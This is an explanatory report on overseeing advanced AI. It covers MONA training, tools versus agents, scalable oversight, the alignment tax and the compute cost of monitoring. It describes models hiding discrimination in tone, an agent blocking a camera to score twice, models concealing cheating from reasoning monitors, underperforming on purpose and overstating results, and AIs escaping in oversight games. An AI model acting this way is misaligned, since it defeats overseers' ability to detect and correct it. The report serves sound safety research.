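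The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 and almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but wrote that an English teacher with identical figures had very little disposable income. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's score dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and its score did not change when the nationalities were switched.

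In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality in the tone, so the penalty hadn't taught it to do this. The researchers think the model hid it because it already tended to avoid the subject before training.

The third environment was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. The intended solution was to push in one box. An agent trained to plan far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original researchers' data for a version with neural networks, in which ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating in 91.5% of cases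 and MONA in none. The MONA agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

These results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the cheating returned when the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, because the agent learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone. In the grid game, they added random errors to the approval. The agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but even with large errors, they found a planning length that gave good results without cheating.

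That game used approval calculated from a perfect solution, which no real overseer has. Heath used approval from a trained model instead. The best version never cheated, but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had probably not learned the task yet. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well MONA would work with a realistic overseer.

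### What MONA gives up

In these experiments, most of the reward MONA lost was reward the researchers didn't want the agent to earn. In the programming task, the MONA model scored lower but wrote better programs, and in the loan task, the lost points would have come from discrimination. A developer that looked only at the training score would have chosen the cheating model both times.

MONA could keep an agent from learning a good strategy if no overseer could see why it was good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which made a move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that experts first took for a blunder. Go has an exact rule for who wins, so the game's result could show that the move was good. MONA would have had difficulty learning it, because an overseer would not have approved. The researchers also show that MONA can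 surpass an expert in theory. If the approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do after each possible step, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. But nobody has measured how much performance a frontier agent would lose on real work if it were trained with MONA.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. MONA would offer little protection if a developer treated a full day of an agent's work as one step and evaluated it only at the end.

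MONA makes verification easier by breaking a long plan into pieces that somebody can judge. It doesn't make the model's reasoning readable or its mistakes reversible. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, except where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable, because they thought developers could still find and fix most cheating by monitoring. Their evidence comes from two-step tasks and a toy game. They also built an auction in which they expected agents to learn to collude, but the agents never settled into collusion with or without MONA, so the auction couldn't show whether MONA helps.

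### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known reply to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first half of the argument is economic. Customers want a finished job, and a person who approves each step eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose an AI system takes nine hours to plan and carry out a job, and a person takes one hour to review it. If the system becomes 100 times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes with the review and about five without it.

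The reviewer may also contribute less over time. Gwern writes that in chess tournaments that paired people with computers, the human players at first improved the computer's play, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games. People who rely on a system lose practice, check its answers less carefully and may end up approving everything. A tool's summary can also omit the most important drawback.

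The second half of the argument is that agents learn better than tools. A tool learns from the data its developers give it, while an agent can look for the examples it most needs, run experiments and practise. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool. That is true of ability, but the argument doesn't account for accidents. In the earlier formula, an agent with a larger benefit could still be worth less than a tool if people caught fewer of its mistakes.

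*Tools want to become agents* gives a separate reason that does not depend on commercial pressure. Asking a tool for the best plan means asking how to make the most of the available resources. The tool may be the most capable of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

The spread of agents by late 2026 supports the economic argument. Frontier developers now sell agents to customers, and OpenAI relies heavily on them for its own research. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book that opposes building superintelligence, attributes this to business sense and user demand. Karnofsky had expected tools to be the normal form of general AI, but this turned out to be wrong. He was right that deciding and acting are separable, but this also means that a customer can turn a model that only gives advice into an agent by writing a short program that carries out whatever the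 model recommends.

The argument about learning looks only partly right. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at programming and mathematics, but they still acquire much of their knowledge in pretraining, from text they had no part in choosing. People have also remained more useful than Gwern's chess example suggests, because OpenAI's agents still often need help with longer tasks. Drexler was right that agents would become products that perform tasks on request, but a single general model usually does work he would have divided among specialists.

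The designers respond differently to the pressure to build agents. Karnofsky argued that a programmer who released an agent to win a race would probably ignore theories of safe design too, so the remedy was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Drexler thinks people can guide and monitor AI development without approving every step, and can reserve closer control for systems that act in the world. Bengio and colleagues would prefer that developers not build general agents, but offer the guardrail in case they do, while MONA is designed for agents from the start.

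The last two answers fit the market of 2026 best. If customers will turn tools into agents anyway, a developer gains little oversight by selling only the tool, unless it also controls how customers connect the tool to other software. It can gain more by choosing between agents with different training and safeguards. Tools remain a realistic alternative where the customer wants information, such as a mathematical proof or a list of molecules to test.

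### Ordering technologies by their effect on risk

A different proposal is to rank technologies by their effect on total risk, regardless of how easy they are to oversee. Bostrom called this differential technological development and discussed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues apply the idea to research funding and regulation. They focus on timing, because a protective technology does the most good if it arrives before the danger.

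A technology can reduce the risk from another technology or replace it with something safer, as low-emission energy replaces fossil fuels. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives a possible early example from ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of how to defend cities, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

This approach often leads to the same choices as ranking by ease of oversight. Under either, developers would prioritise better monitoring tools over the agents that need monitoring, and would choose a checkable proof system over a research agent if the proof system could meet the same need with less risk.

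Differential development and ranking by ease of oversight lead to different choices when a system is easy to oversee but dangerous in other people's hands. For example, a company might be able to check every result of a program that finds security flaws, and switch the program off at once. The program would rank high for ease of oversight, but releasing it before other companies had repaired the flaws could help attackers more than defenders. Under differential development, defenders would get access first.

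The opposite conflict arises when a defensive technology is hard to check. Suppose an AI system searches sewage samples for signs of an engineered virus that no one has seen before. Its developers can't measure how often it would detect such a virus, because they have no real examples to test it on. The system would rank low by ease of oversight but might rank near the top under differential development.

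Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 1% chance of an outbreak that would cause 10,000 units of harm, for an expected loss of 100. A system that works would cut this loss by 30%. If the system doesn't work, it would raise the loss by 10%, because false confidence in it would lead governments to neglect other precautions. Building it is then worthwhile if the chance that it works is above 25%, the point at which the expected benefit (0.25 × 30) equals the expected harm (0.75 × 10).

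A developer could learn more by adding harmless engineered genetic material to some samples and counting how often the system finds it. This wouldn't reproduce a real attack, but it might show whether the chance of success is nearer 10% or 60%. The developer could also limit the harm from a failure by keeping existing tests in use alongside the system. With those precautions still in place, even a small chance of success would justify some spending, although the system's detection rate would remain uncertain.

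## The objection that the most important work is hard to check

Much of the research on making AI safe is as hard to check as the sewage detector. A team with a new method for giving models human values can't run it through a proof checker, and may not learn for years whether it still works in more capable systems. This leads to the most serious objection to oversight ranking:

1. The work that matters most for a safe outcome, such as alignment research, strategy, ethics and long-range forecasting, is hard to check.
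2. A ranking by ease of oversight puts hard-to-check work last.
3. So a developer that follows the ranking speeds up everything except the work it most needs.

The second premise is weaker than it looks because oversight depends on correctability as well as verifiability. An AI system that only drafts memos on whether to delay a model's release is hard to verify but easy to correct, because people can discard the memos. It becomes much harder to correct once it acts on its own advice, for example by training its successor. The objection is therefore strongest if verifiability counts most in the ranking, or if developers want AI to do this work without waiting for people.

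### How measurable goals crowd out the rest

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how a preference for measurable goals could end badly without any sudden disaster. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her has no quick way to test whether the help was any good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well.

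Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for whatever scores best. People will hand more decisions to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what they want, and the stand-ins will gradually match the real aims less well. For example, law enforcement might reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people can notice such failures and improve the measures, but Christiano expects these systems to become too complicated for human reasoning to repair. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for some time.

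This is a scenario with no data behind its pace, and it only partly supports the objection. Christiano's warning is about easily measured targets, and a good oversight rule would account for it too. The persuasive chatbot ranked last for verifiability in the comparison of five systems, even though a company could count how many people it persuades in a day. The rule goes wrong if staff ask whether they can measure something about a system's work instead of whether they can check what they want from it.

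In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a version of this problem in pay, where workers divide their effort between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so the employer may do better to pay a flat wage. For example, a teacher whose bonus depends on test scores may stop teaching anything that isn't on the test.

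Suppose a developer has ten units of research effort to divide between making models more capable, which it can measure, and making them safe, which it mostly can't. The value of the work is the product of the two amounts, because a capable model that nobody dares to use is worth little, and so is a safe model that can't do anything. An even split gives 5 × 5, or 25, while spending nine units on capability and one on safety gives only 9.

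Better AI tools for the measured task don't change the best split. If they triple what each unit of measured effort achieves, the lopsided split gives 27 × 1, or 27, which is hardly more than the 25 the even split gave without the tools. The even split now gives 15 × 5, or 75.

This result comes from multiplying the two amounts. If the value were their sum, the developer with the new tools should put all ten units into the measured task. The objection therefore depends on hard-to-check research making the rest of the work more valuable. That seems true of alignment research, at least once systems are powerful enough to do serious damage.

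### How well AI does hard-to-score research

Pachocki observes that current training methods improve easy-to-measure abilities faster, which suggests that AI is already speeding up easy-to-check work more than hard-to-check work. Several tests from 2026 give an idea of the gap.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. Those researchers then graded its work as conference reviewers would. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

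The agent failed mostly because of poor judgment. Its hypotheses were close to those of the human researchers, but it tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. In both runs it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of its model budget unspent. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found. It responded by adding caveats but kept the same approach.

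Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. When the researchers repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same failures, although newer models have since replaced both models. Research is also hard for people to judge. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

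*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. The final result was easy to score, but nothing scored the models' decisions along the way about which ideas to try.

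The models do better on more ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded them on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tested six models in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

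These results partly support the objection. If AI mainly speeds up research that is easy to check, developers will tend to do more of that research anyway, and ranking goals by ease of oversight would push them further toward it. But developers lose little by not handing hard-to-check research to AI, because AI isn't good at it yet. They will lose more as models' judgment improves, which could happen quickly.

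### Whether to hand the work to AI

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers what developers should do when people can no longer keep up. Full deference means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building better-aligned successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks deferring in a hurry would pose huge risks and gaining more time would be much better. However, he expects deference to become increasingly hard to avoid.

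The difficulty is mostly time. Suppose a cautious company is three months ahead of a reckless competitor, and the research needed to make the next systems safe would take people 25 years. AI would have to work 100 times faster than people to finish in those three months. If checking the research takes people as long as doing it, and AI tools make them ten times faster, the review alone would take two and a half years.

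Greenblatt hopes that the first systems to receive this trust wouldn't have to be perfect. If they were aligned and wise enough, they would make their successors more so, and each generation would improve the next. Greenblatt is fairly confident that such a "Basin of Good Deference" exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. Given a good start and a lead of about a month, Greenblatt puts the chance that the systems would manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%. This estimate doesn't include the chance of getting a good start, and getting one may be the hardest part.

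To improve that chance, Greenblatt would defer to systems just above the minimum ability required. Less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming, which means secretly working towards their own goals while appearing to cooperate. People could also hand over some tasks and keep others, such as strategy, until later systems were ready for them.

The minimum ability includes sound judgment on messy questions where feedback is poor or absent. One proposal is therefore to improve AI's conceptual reasoning before its other abilities. A smaller model could then do the work, and it would probably be worse at deceiving its overseers than a larger one. But a model that reasons better about strategy may also reason better about evading tests. Companies have little commercial reason to pursue this proposal, since customers can't easily tell which model gives better advice about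 the next ten years. Nobody has a reliable test of sound judgment, so ranking by ease of oversight would also put the project near the bottom, which makes this the most convincing case for the objection.

OpenAI is betting that its automated AI researcher can help with alignment. Pachocki doubts that people will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned in training to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. He also says that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally come with progress in AI overall. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models.

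The weakness of this plan is that people would need to trust the automated researcher before they could rely on its findings about whether AI is trustworthy. Pachocki himself believes no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a way to use automated researchers without first understanding alignment in depth. During training, staff would audit the model with many largely independent methods, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit raised an alarm, they would look for the cause and restart from an earlier stage of training. They would keep monitoring the model after release. Staff can verify that a model has passed several different audits even though nobody can directly verify that it is aligned.

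How strongly passing the audits suggests that a model is safe depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose each of the six audits misses half of all dangerously misaligned models, and their errors are independent. A misaligned model then passes all six only one time in 64. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, and aligned models always pass, about 1.5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, the figure is about 61%, because staff keep retraining until a model passes. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and expects the approach to start failing once models reason about AI safety much better than people do.

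### Breaking a question up or arguing it out

The best reply to the objection is that developers can make important work easier to check. This is the aim of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer, such as a person, can supervise a stronger AI system.

One method is decomposition, which means splitting a hard question into easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a version called iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. It could work like this:

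1. A person splits a hard question into five easier ones, and copies of a model answer them.
2. The person combines the five answers into one.
3. Training teaches the model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person uses the improved model to tackle a harder question in the same way.

In the fourth round, the person still reads only five answers, but these draw on the equivalent of 625 (5⁴) of the original simple answers. Nobody has to judge more than a small step. However, a mistake that the model learns in the first round can affect every later answer, and some work doesn't split well. Five reviewers who each read one chapter of a strategy might all approve it, even though the chapters contradict each other.

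Debate, which Irving and colleagues also proposed in 2018, uses competition instead. Two models defend opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and each attacks the flaws in the other's case. Ideally, the dispute narrows to a point the judge can check. The judge then picks a winner, and training can reward that model.

For example, one model might argue that an experiment shows a new training method makes models more honest, and the other might reply that the test questions were already in the training data. The judge can check that reply by searching the data for the questions, without having to understand the whole experiment.

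Debate works if exposing a lie is easier than defending one. A dishonest model might still win with an argument so long and tangled that its opponent can't find the faulty step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points to theoretical work on when debate remains sound despite such arguments, but the theory doesn't show how well real models and judges would do.

### How oversight fares as the gap grows

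Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger model. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They measured general ability with public chatbot ratings, then had models play four games against each other. The table gives their estimates of how often the overseer succeeds when the other model is 400 points stronger in general ability.

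| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but the percentages aren't directly comparable across games. A judge who guessed at random in Debate would be right half the time, and at this gap the actual judge does barely better than that. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. Success generally falls further as the overseen model gets stronger.

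The effect of ability on performance is more encouraging for debate. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage over them. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

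They also modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose one large step would succeed 40% of the time, and each of three smaller steps 80% of the time. All three smaller steps would succeed 51% of the time, so the chain is better. When the game favours the attacker, though, a single step seems to work best. The risk also recurs with every new generation of models. If each generation has a 5% chance of failure, the chance of getting through ten without a failure is about 60%.

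The games are much simpler than real research, and the models were deceptive only because their prompts told them to be. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested something closer to what a developer would need in training. One model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with hearing only from the solver, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

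Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In one pairing where debate didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one, because it mostly repeated the critic's view. In the pairings where debate helped, nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement, so a developer could save computing power by leaving out the rebuttals.

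All of these problems had known answers, and nobody has shown that the method carries over to a research plan or an ethical question. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the experts, which hints that it might. But the AI reviewers never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds, so being right about two bad papers doesn't show that they can recognize a good one.

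Developers don't seem to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production, and no research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated research produces.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much people achieve. The gap can widen even as oversight tools improve. If AI critics let staff review 300 results a week instead of 100, but agents produce 1,000 instead of 100, the number of unreviewed results rises from zero to 700 a week.

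### Rewarding work that becomes easier to check

Ranking tasks by how easy they are to oversee now would leave hard-to-check work at the bottom and give nobody a reason to make it easier to check. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of planted errors in one AI system's bug fixes but only 40% in another's alignment proposals, so the ranking favours the bug fixes. If a modest budget for breaking proposals into smaller parts and using critics could raise the 40% to 75%, that improvement might be worth more than any number of extra bug fixes. Developers should therefore rank projects partly by how much easier they could become to oversee and how much that would cost.

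A team should get most of this credit only after it demonstrates an improvement. Otherwise, every team will say that its work is about to become checkable. The developer also has to guard against the failure Christiano describes, in which a team makes its work checkable by replacing the real goal with one that is easier to measure.

Developers can estimate how many errors a quick check misses by comparing it with a more thorough one. Suppose AI critics approve 80 of 100 proposals, and experts then study a random 20 of those in depth and reject eight. At that rate, about 32 of the 80 approved proposals are probably bad, so the team still needs to improve the quick check.

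Some questions will stay hard to check however much developers spend, such as how much risk the present generation may impose on later ones. Holmström and Milgrom argue that an employer can gain by giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that rewards for the measurable tasks don't draw effort away from the rest. A developer could protect work on these questions in a similar way, by setting aside a fixed budget for people who work on them, with AI as an adviser, and leaving that budget out of the ranking.

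The minimum bar should still apply once an AI system starts acting on its own conclusions, for example by training a successor based on an alignment argument that nobody can check.

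## What oversight costs in performance, computing power and time

Setting a minimum bar costs a developer very little, but getting a system over it takes monitors, extra training and sometimes a slower design. Researchers call the cost of this the alignment tax: what a developer gives up in performance, money or time to make a system safer than the best unsafe alternative. It has four parts:

- Lost performance: the safer system completes fewer tasks.
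- Extra computing: the developer runs monitors alongside an agent, or lets a model reason for longer.
- Delay: a project waits while staff build and test safeguards.
- Products not built: the developer drops a project because nobody could oversee the result.

A developer can often trade performance, computing power and time against one another. If a safer model scores three points lower, the developer could recover those points by training it for longer, which takes more computing power and time. Adding up separate estimates of lost performance, extra computing power and delay can therefore count the same loss twice.

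### Early measurements

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used the term "alignment tax" for performance lost through alignment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They tried prompts and some light training to make language models more helpful, honest and harmless, and found that this didn't reduce the performance of large models.

A year later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, did find a loss in performance. Training GPT-3 on people's ratings lowered its scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining text back in removed much of the loss. For the largest model, the training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3 (about 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640). People also preferred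 the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Safety training seems to reduce performance more in reasoning models than in others. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues gave safety training to models that had already learned to reason. The models became safer but less accurate on reasoning tests, and they lost more accuracy when the training examples were flat refusals than when the examples included reasoning.

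All three studies measured what developers give up for better behaviour, which isn't the same as easier oversight. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to measuring the trade-off for oversight in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, its solutions became harder to follow, and people checking them under time limits made nearly twice as many mistakes. The researchers then rewarded solutions that a smaller model could check. People could check these more easily too, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone.

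### A smaller model that reasons for longer

The monitorability tax is the part of the alignment tax that comes from keeping a model's reasoning readable by monitors. Much of the evidence about this tax comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 study by Guan and colleagues. According to OpenAI, the study used 13 evaluations in 24 environments, covering the three kinds of test described earlier: spotting the effect of a change to the task, identifying the method a model used, and predicting a property of the result. For tests of method, experts first list the few valid ways to reach an answer, such as the theorems that could solve a problem.

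The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Tests that change the task must also correct for how often the model would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 20% of the time without a hint and 60% with one. The hint caused only 40 of those 60 percentage points, so a monitor shouldn't be expected to find its influence in every such answer.

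Estimates of a hint's effect are also noisy, since the researchers sampled each problem only 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their original method kept many problems on which the hint seemed to matter only by chance, an error related to the optimizer's curse. Their new method uses 60% of the samples to choose the problems and the rest to measure the effect. With it, they found that one apparent fall in monitorability, late in a large training run, was an artefact. The model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose, so the monitor had very little left to detect.

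A model doesn't have to write down everything to score well on monitorability. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, which any competent monitor can fill in. Oversight therefore sacrifices less performance, computing power and time than it would if developers insisted on a complete record of the model's thinking.

To find out what developers give up for monitorability, the researchers trained a family of models with amounts of pretraining compute that varied a hundredfold. They then trained every model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, ran each at many levels of reasoning effort, and compared models of equal ability. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both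 the extra compute that the longer reasoning takes and any small loss of ability that remains.

OpenAI's summary gives no typical figure for the extra computing, but the approximate arithmetic is simple. The computing needed to write each token (a word or word fragment) is roughly proportional to a model's size, so:

computing multiple = (tokens the small model writes ÷ tokens the large model writes) × (small model's size ÷ large model's size)

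If the small model is a tenth of the size and writes 30 times as many tokens, it uses three times as much computing power as the large one. If it writes only ten times as many, it uses no extra computing power, but it still takes longer because a model writes its tokens in order. A small model that writes three times as fast but has 30 times as much to write takes ten times as long to answer. This may not matter for an overnight research job, but it would for a customer waiting at a screen. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time.

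The experiment has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern. They also tested the models on the same kinds of task used in training, so a small model that keeps up in mathematics might fall behind on unfamiliar work.

After a model answers, a monitor can also ask it a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and read the reasoning it writes before replying. This improved monitoring, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. The replies alone helped less than the reasoning behind them. Developers can limit these questions to suspicious cases, which takes less computing power than having the model reason longer on every task.

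### Whether this still works for 2026 models

The general pattern has held up, but oversight probably now requires a greater sacrifice of performance, computing power or time. The pattern fits OpenAI's November 2026 finding that better pretraining helps models reason without written steps.

GPT-6 Astra shows why longer reasoning may no longer be enough to make a model easy to monitor. Its safety documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths". So a developer generally can't make Astra as easy to monitor as Sol by having it write as much. The developer could use Sol instead, but would lose whatever only Astra can do. If no smaller model can match Astra on a task, however long it reasons, the developer has to accept worse performance on that task in exchange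 for easier monitoring.

Astra's design may be part of the reason. draganover cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If so, Astra can take more reasoning steps without using written text as working memory. A developer that wanted to keep its model dependent on written text would have to give up this design and the performance that comes with it.

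In 2025, Guan and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of monitorability in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, though they warned that bigger runs might differ. That reassuring result looks weaker now. The less encouraging November finding on reinforcement learning relied on indirect measures, so it doesn't directly contradict theirs, but developers shouldn't assume the tax will stay at its 2025 level.

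### The price of readable reasoning in training

A developer also incurs the monitorability tax when it forgoes a training method that would improve the model. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) describes such a case. Programming agents were trained partly on a monitor's verdict about their reasoning. A little of this pressure made them more capable and better behaved, but with too much they kept cheating and stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Because that change is hard to notice from outside, the paper suggests that developers might have to do without this kind of training and the early improvement it brings. The accidental penalty at Google, which Cheng reported, had a similar effect on what the model wrote.

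Bakker and Anwar put numbers on another tradeoff. Developers like to shorten a model's reasoning because every token costs money, but the shortened text may leave out what a monitor needs. The researchers trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly. Another model then graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 on how complete and readable it was. On a set of hard science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Their extra stage of training, which rewards reasoning that makes the output easier to predict, recovered part of the loss and kept most of the savings:

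| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Accuracy on the second and third tests stayed the same or improved, so the drawback was almost entirely extra computing. If the shortening had cut a typical chain of thought from 1,000 tokens to 400, keeping about 80% of the savings would bring it back up to roughly 520. That is 30% more than the model with the shortest reasoning uses but 48% less than the original, so whether oversight added computing depends on which model is the baseline.

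The training had a worse trade-off for a model whose reasoning had not been shortened. At the looser of two settings, GPT-OSS-120B's average reasoning on the science questions grew by about 60%, from about 71 sentences to 115. The share of answers with at least one passage of reasoning that clearly affected the result rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, which is within the margin of error, so the extra text might bring very little benefit.

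Some gains in monitorability require nothing beyond ordinary training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tracked two small models through ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with no reward for readable reasoning. Averaged over the two models, monitorability rose by 0.06 to 0.17 on the g-mean² scale in the first 300 training steps, depending on the kind of training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09.

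The gain in monitorability depended heavily on the training data. When the larger of the two models trained only on science, it became harder to monitor on programming tasks. Training the models to follow detailed instructions helped most. Adding 600 steps of it after general training raised the larger model's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64. Those steps use computing power, and instruction training alone didn't make the models more capable overall. Letting the models write longer answers during training could improve their performance but reduce the gain in monitorability, so the tradeoff between the two can return as developers push for more ability. These models are far smaller than Astra, and the researchers found only a weak link between ability and monitorability.

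### OpenAI's 20% estimate

A model's readable reasoning is useless for oversight unless something monitors it, and monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it.

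In OpenAI's system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events, using more computing power as the concern grows. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

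Because of these stages, the cost depends on how often the detectors find something suspicious. In an invented example, the detectors add 2% to the cost of running an agent, and the investigators use as much computing as the work they examine. Oversight then adds 20% in total if the detectors send 18% of the work to the investigators, but 10% if they send 8%. OpenAI says its own cost varies substantially between workloads.

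The 20% figure applies to the computing used for the work OpenAI monitors, not to all of its computing. In August, the monitoring requirement covered reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and used models at least as capable as Sol, as well as every use of Astra with tools. If such work took up 40% of a company's computing, monitoring it would add 8% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the figure relates to internal research. In September, OpenAI extended monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing power this takes as "significant" but gives no number.

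The estimate also leaves out staff time. If the system sends 100 false alarms a week and three people each spend half an hour on every one, that takes 150 hours a week, or about four full-time jobs. The interruptions probably disrupt work more than the lost hours do.

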